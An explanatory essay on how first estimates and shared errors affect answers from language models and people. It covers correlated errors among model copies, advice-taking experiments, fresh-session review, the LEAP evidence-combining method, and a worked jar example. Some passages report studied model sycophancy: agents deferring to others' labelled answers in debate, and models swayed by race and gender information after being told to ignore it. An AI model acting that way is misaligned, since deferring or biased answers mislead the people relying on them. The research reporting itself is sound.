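Copies of a model that answer in separate sessions are independent only in how their answers vary around the model's average. Suppose a model's estimates for the jar of 410 disks average 330. One session gives 270 and another 390, and you couldn't have predicted from the first estimate whether the second would be above or below average. Fortuna and Bertalanič confirmed this for their Fermi questions. Once they subtracted each model's average answer to a question in a given run, the remaining errors of any two copies had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03.

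But all the sessions scatter around 330, not 410. The shared part of the error, 90.6% for the median model, is also the correlation between two copies' errors across questions. By the formula for effective voters, 30 copies are therefore equivalent to only 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent answers. Averaging the answers of 30 copies cut the typical model's error by just 1.7%. Without the shared error, averaging would have cut it by 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the copies' answers by 93% but the shared part of the error by only about 1%.

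Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, altered the groups' error by about 1% at most. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in competition mathematics, giving each copy of the model a different strategy, such as working backwards, also failed to fix the problem.

Errors are less correlated between different models than between copies of one model, but the correlation is still strong. In the Fermi study it was 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would be worth 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with groups of copies. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a group of copies of its most accurate member.

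Studies with multiple-choice answers agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, and their verdicts were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that above 2.6. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting doesn't show which one.

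An independent first round is still useful for language models. It keeps one answer that is wrong by chance from influencing the others, and it shows how much the answers differ before discussion makes them more alike. But agreement among copies of a model does not confirm that their answer is right.

### Keeping people from forming a first estimate

Experimenters can keep a person from making a first estimate, though they can't hide one that the person has already made. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. One group could form an opinion first, while a "blindfolded" group could not and had to rely on the estimates they were given.

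In all three studies, the blindfolded group was more accurate. People who had their own opinion held on to it and made too little use of the others' figures, while the blindfolded group weighed those figures evenly. The blindfolded group was also less confident.

This is good evidence that having an opinion can interfere with using advice, but the procedure also discards everything the person knows. That loss matters little when the question is about calories and several other people's estimates are available. If the person is an expert and the advice comes from one amateur, the same procedure would make the answer worse.

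In *Pushing Away from Representative Advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared people who made an estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Both groups could think about the question. In five studies, people who saw the advice first were less likely to end up close to it, which suggests that a stated first estimate is not the only obstacle to using advice. They started from the advice and adjusted away from it, even when it was a typical estimate that they should have kept. They also judged it less favourably and looked for more reasons to depart from it.

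The advice had become the new anchor. People move too little from an anchor that is far too high or low, but if it is about right, moving at all is likely to be a mistake. People who already have an estimate can instead compare it with the advice, and may find that the advice confirms it.

The two experiments' results differ because only the blindfold left people without opinions of their own. Rader and colleagues' participants still formed opinions after seeing the advice, and used them to adjust it. So getting advice first is not the same as hiding a first estimate. Language models have shown a different problem. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer, the model no longer stuck to that answer but followed an adviser far too readily.

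### Reviewing a draft in a fresh session

When the task is to review a finished text, starting a new session is enough to hide the earlier work. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions, with three runs of each. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported problems that matched a planted error with the share of planted errors that the model found.

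| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review, with the first one visible | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the original request and the finished text | 23.8% |
| Fresh session with the finished text only | 28.6% |

The second review in the same session was significantly worse than the review in a fresh session (p = 0.004). The fresh review was not significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), and both found about 1.4 of the five errors in each text. This comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to open a new session. The fresh review was also not significantly better than a fresh review that included the original request (p = 0.057).

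An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage for the fresh review over all three alternatives. The corrected version leaves out one run of the single same-session review because the run's records might not be the model's unedited output. With that run included, all three differences would be significant. The fresh review's lead also came largely from its first run, where it scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs.

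Even the surviving result has other explanations. The model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh reviews in English, while the texts and the list of planted errors were in Korean. The model could also see the first same-session review when it wrote the second. If it looked for new problems instead of repeating those already reported, it would have scored worse without being anchored.

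In a related test, Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a group's final answer, with or without the discussion that led to it, and asked whether they wanted to change it. On the yes/no questions, agents challenged the answer 60% less often when they could see the discussion. But their challenges did not improve the answers in either case. Hiding the discussion may make agents more willing to object without making them better at judging which objections are right.

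*Cross-Context Review* also cites a study by Tsui (2026), in which 14 models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it appeared to come from outside. The average "blind spot" rate was 64.5%. This suggests that models fail to correct errors partly because the errors appear to be their own.

### Judging each piece of evidence separately

A fresh session discards the first estimate along with its influence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, hide the first estimate but still use it. After an ordinary search for evidence, one call to the model produces a prior, meaning a starting probability, without seeing any of the evidence. (If there is a reliable numerical history, such as past share prices, a program calculates the prior from that.) Further calls each see the question and a single piece of evidence, and report how strongly it supports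 each possible answer. No call sees the prior, the other evidence or a running total. A program then combines everything by Bayes' rule:

final odds = starting odds × strength of evidence 1 × strength of evidence 2 × …

Suppose an event has a starting probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. A news report that is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it is not raises the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. The model judged the report in a call that did not include the 30%, so that figure could not have anchored its judgement, but the program still gives the 30% its full weight when it calculates the new odds.

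Chen and colleagues compared this with giving the model all the evidence in one prompt. The test questions included forecasts and searches for hard-to-find information. The forecast score combines several question types, and calibration error is the gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right.

| Method | Forecast score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Tokens per question |
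|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.651 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 5,733 |
| The same with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 0.674 | 0.250 | 0.147 | 11,753 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.643 | 0.281 | 0.213 | – |
| LEAP | 0.728 | 0.206 | 0.088 | 11,508 |

LEAP used about twice as many tokens as a single prompt, but the second row shows that neither the extra computation nor access to the prior explains most of its advantage. It improved the forecast score for all five base models and the Brier score for three.

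Without the prior, LEAP did slightly worse than the single prompt. A procedure that hid the first estimate and then discarded it would therefore have lost the benefit. The prior matters most when there is little evidence, because nothing else then prevents a few noisy judgements from producing an extreme forecast.

The separation also creates a problem, because multiplying the strengths assumes that each piece of evidence is independent, and two articles based on the same press release are not. LEAP therefore groups evidence by source and keeps one item from each group. Without this step, calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158.

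These results support the method as a whole more than they support hiding earlier estimates. Chen and colleagues did not test a version in which each call could see the prior or the running total, so the gain may come from using a formula to combine the evidence. Murphy's system kept a running estimate in view, and two of its three models improved. Both systems require the model to assess the evidence step by step, which may matter more than whether it can see an earlier probability.

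### Removing a name, or asking a model to ignore something

Some methods keep an earlier answer visible but try to reduce its influence. In most debates, the prompt tells an agent which answer is its own and which came from others. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) removed these labels and listed the answers in random order. It mainly studied groups in which each agent saw one other agent's answer, and measured what happened when the two agents disagreed.

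When labels showed which agent had written each answer, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other agent's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. The agents were copies of one model, so neither agent's answer was more likely to be right, and the split should be even if authorship had no effect. The labels made agents more deferential in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Batra and colleagues found the opposite in newer small models, which favoured whatever text was labelled "own". Removing the labels should help in both cases, because both habits depend on them.

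Removing names made less difference to the answers. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave up right answers for wrong ones 64% less often, and wrong answers for right ones 15% less often. Yet across the question sets, Choi and colleagues found that accuracy after debate stayed about the same. Agents can still see how many others gave each answer, even without names. Removing names could also do harm in a group where one member knows more. The experiment couldn't test this, because its "doctor" persona was no more accurate than a general assistant.

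A developer might tell a model to disregard a number instead of hiding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared instructions to disregard information with removing it. The information was a person's race and gender, not a number, and the models made yes/no decisions about that person, such as whether to approve a loan. The study tested how close an instruction could bring a model's answer to the one it gave without the information.

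The table shows the average distance from that blind answer in log odds, a scale on which a shift of 3.85 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| "Ignore" instruction | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Rewritten without them, original still in context | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| "What would you decide if you didn't know?" | 9.24 | 5.46 |

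Every instruction moved the models further from their blind answers, although differences between groups of people mostly shrank. Some of the increase may come from the extra wording itself rather than from a failure to ignore information. But the third row is evidence of such a failure, because the original case still affected the model's answer even though the model had a clean version and was asked to consider only that.

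A fresh call to a copy of the model that saw only the redacted case worked. When the researchers gave the models this blind copy's answer, the models mostly adopted it. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. If a model that has seen the hidden information makes the final decision, some of the bias can return.

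Results with numbers are more mixed. Lou and Sun found that telling models to ignore a hint did not work. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, a warning cancelled the pull of the earlier score but not the penalty for having failed before. Leaving out the note about the earlier attempt would have removed both effects.

### One jar, four procedures

These invented numbers illustrate the differences. The jar holds 410 disks. A model's estimates from the photograph average 330 and vary by about 60 from session to session. Its first estimate happens to be low, at 240. Then somebody weighs the jar and works out that it holds about 450.

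| Procedure | Result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Visible revision: the model sees the photograph, its 240 and the weighing | 303 | Nothing, but it underuses the weighing |
| Fresh re-estimate: a new session sees the photograph | Around 330, often anywhere from 270 to 390 | The 240, the reasoning behind it and the weighing |
| Average of 20 independent estimates from the photograph | Close to 330 | The weighing and the reasoning behind each estimate |
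| Hidden estimate plus evidence: a program combines the average of 330 with a separate reading of the weighing | 390 | The reasoning, and anything visible only to someone who sees the photograph and the weighing together |

In the first row, the model is assumed to move 30% of the way from its own figure to the new one, as people typically do with advice. A model that moved further would end up closer to 450.

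The fresh re-estimate escapes the unlucky 240, but it might draw another unlucky number. Averaging takes care of that. With a shared error of 80 disks and random variation of 60, the typical error is

√(80² + 60² ÷ number of sessions)

That is 100 disks for one session, 84 for five and 81 for twenty. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few sessions, and getting below 80 requires new information, however many sessions there are.

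The fourth procedure uses new information, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it. The 390 weights both figures equally. If earlier jars had shown that weighing typically produces half the error of the averaged estimates, and the errors were unrelated, the best weights would be 80% for the weighing and 20% for the average, and the result would be 426. Without such a record, the weights have to be estimated too. Someone could instead give the weighing to the model in a fresh session and let it decide, but without its own estimate in view, it might adopt the 450, as Gemma did with its advisers' answers.

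If the scale were faulty and the weighing suggested 800, equal weights would give 565. Visible revision would give 408, which is almost exactly right, because the first estimate was far too low and offset a measurement that was far too high. One good result is therefore a poor reason to prefer a procedure. The fourth procedure records 330 and 800 separately, and the gap of 470 disks is a reason to check the scale before combining them.
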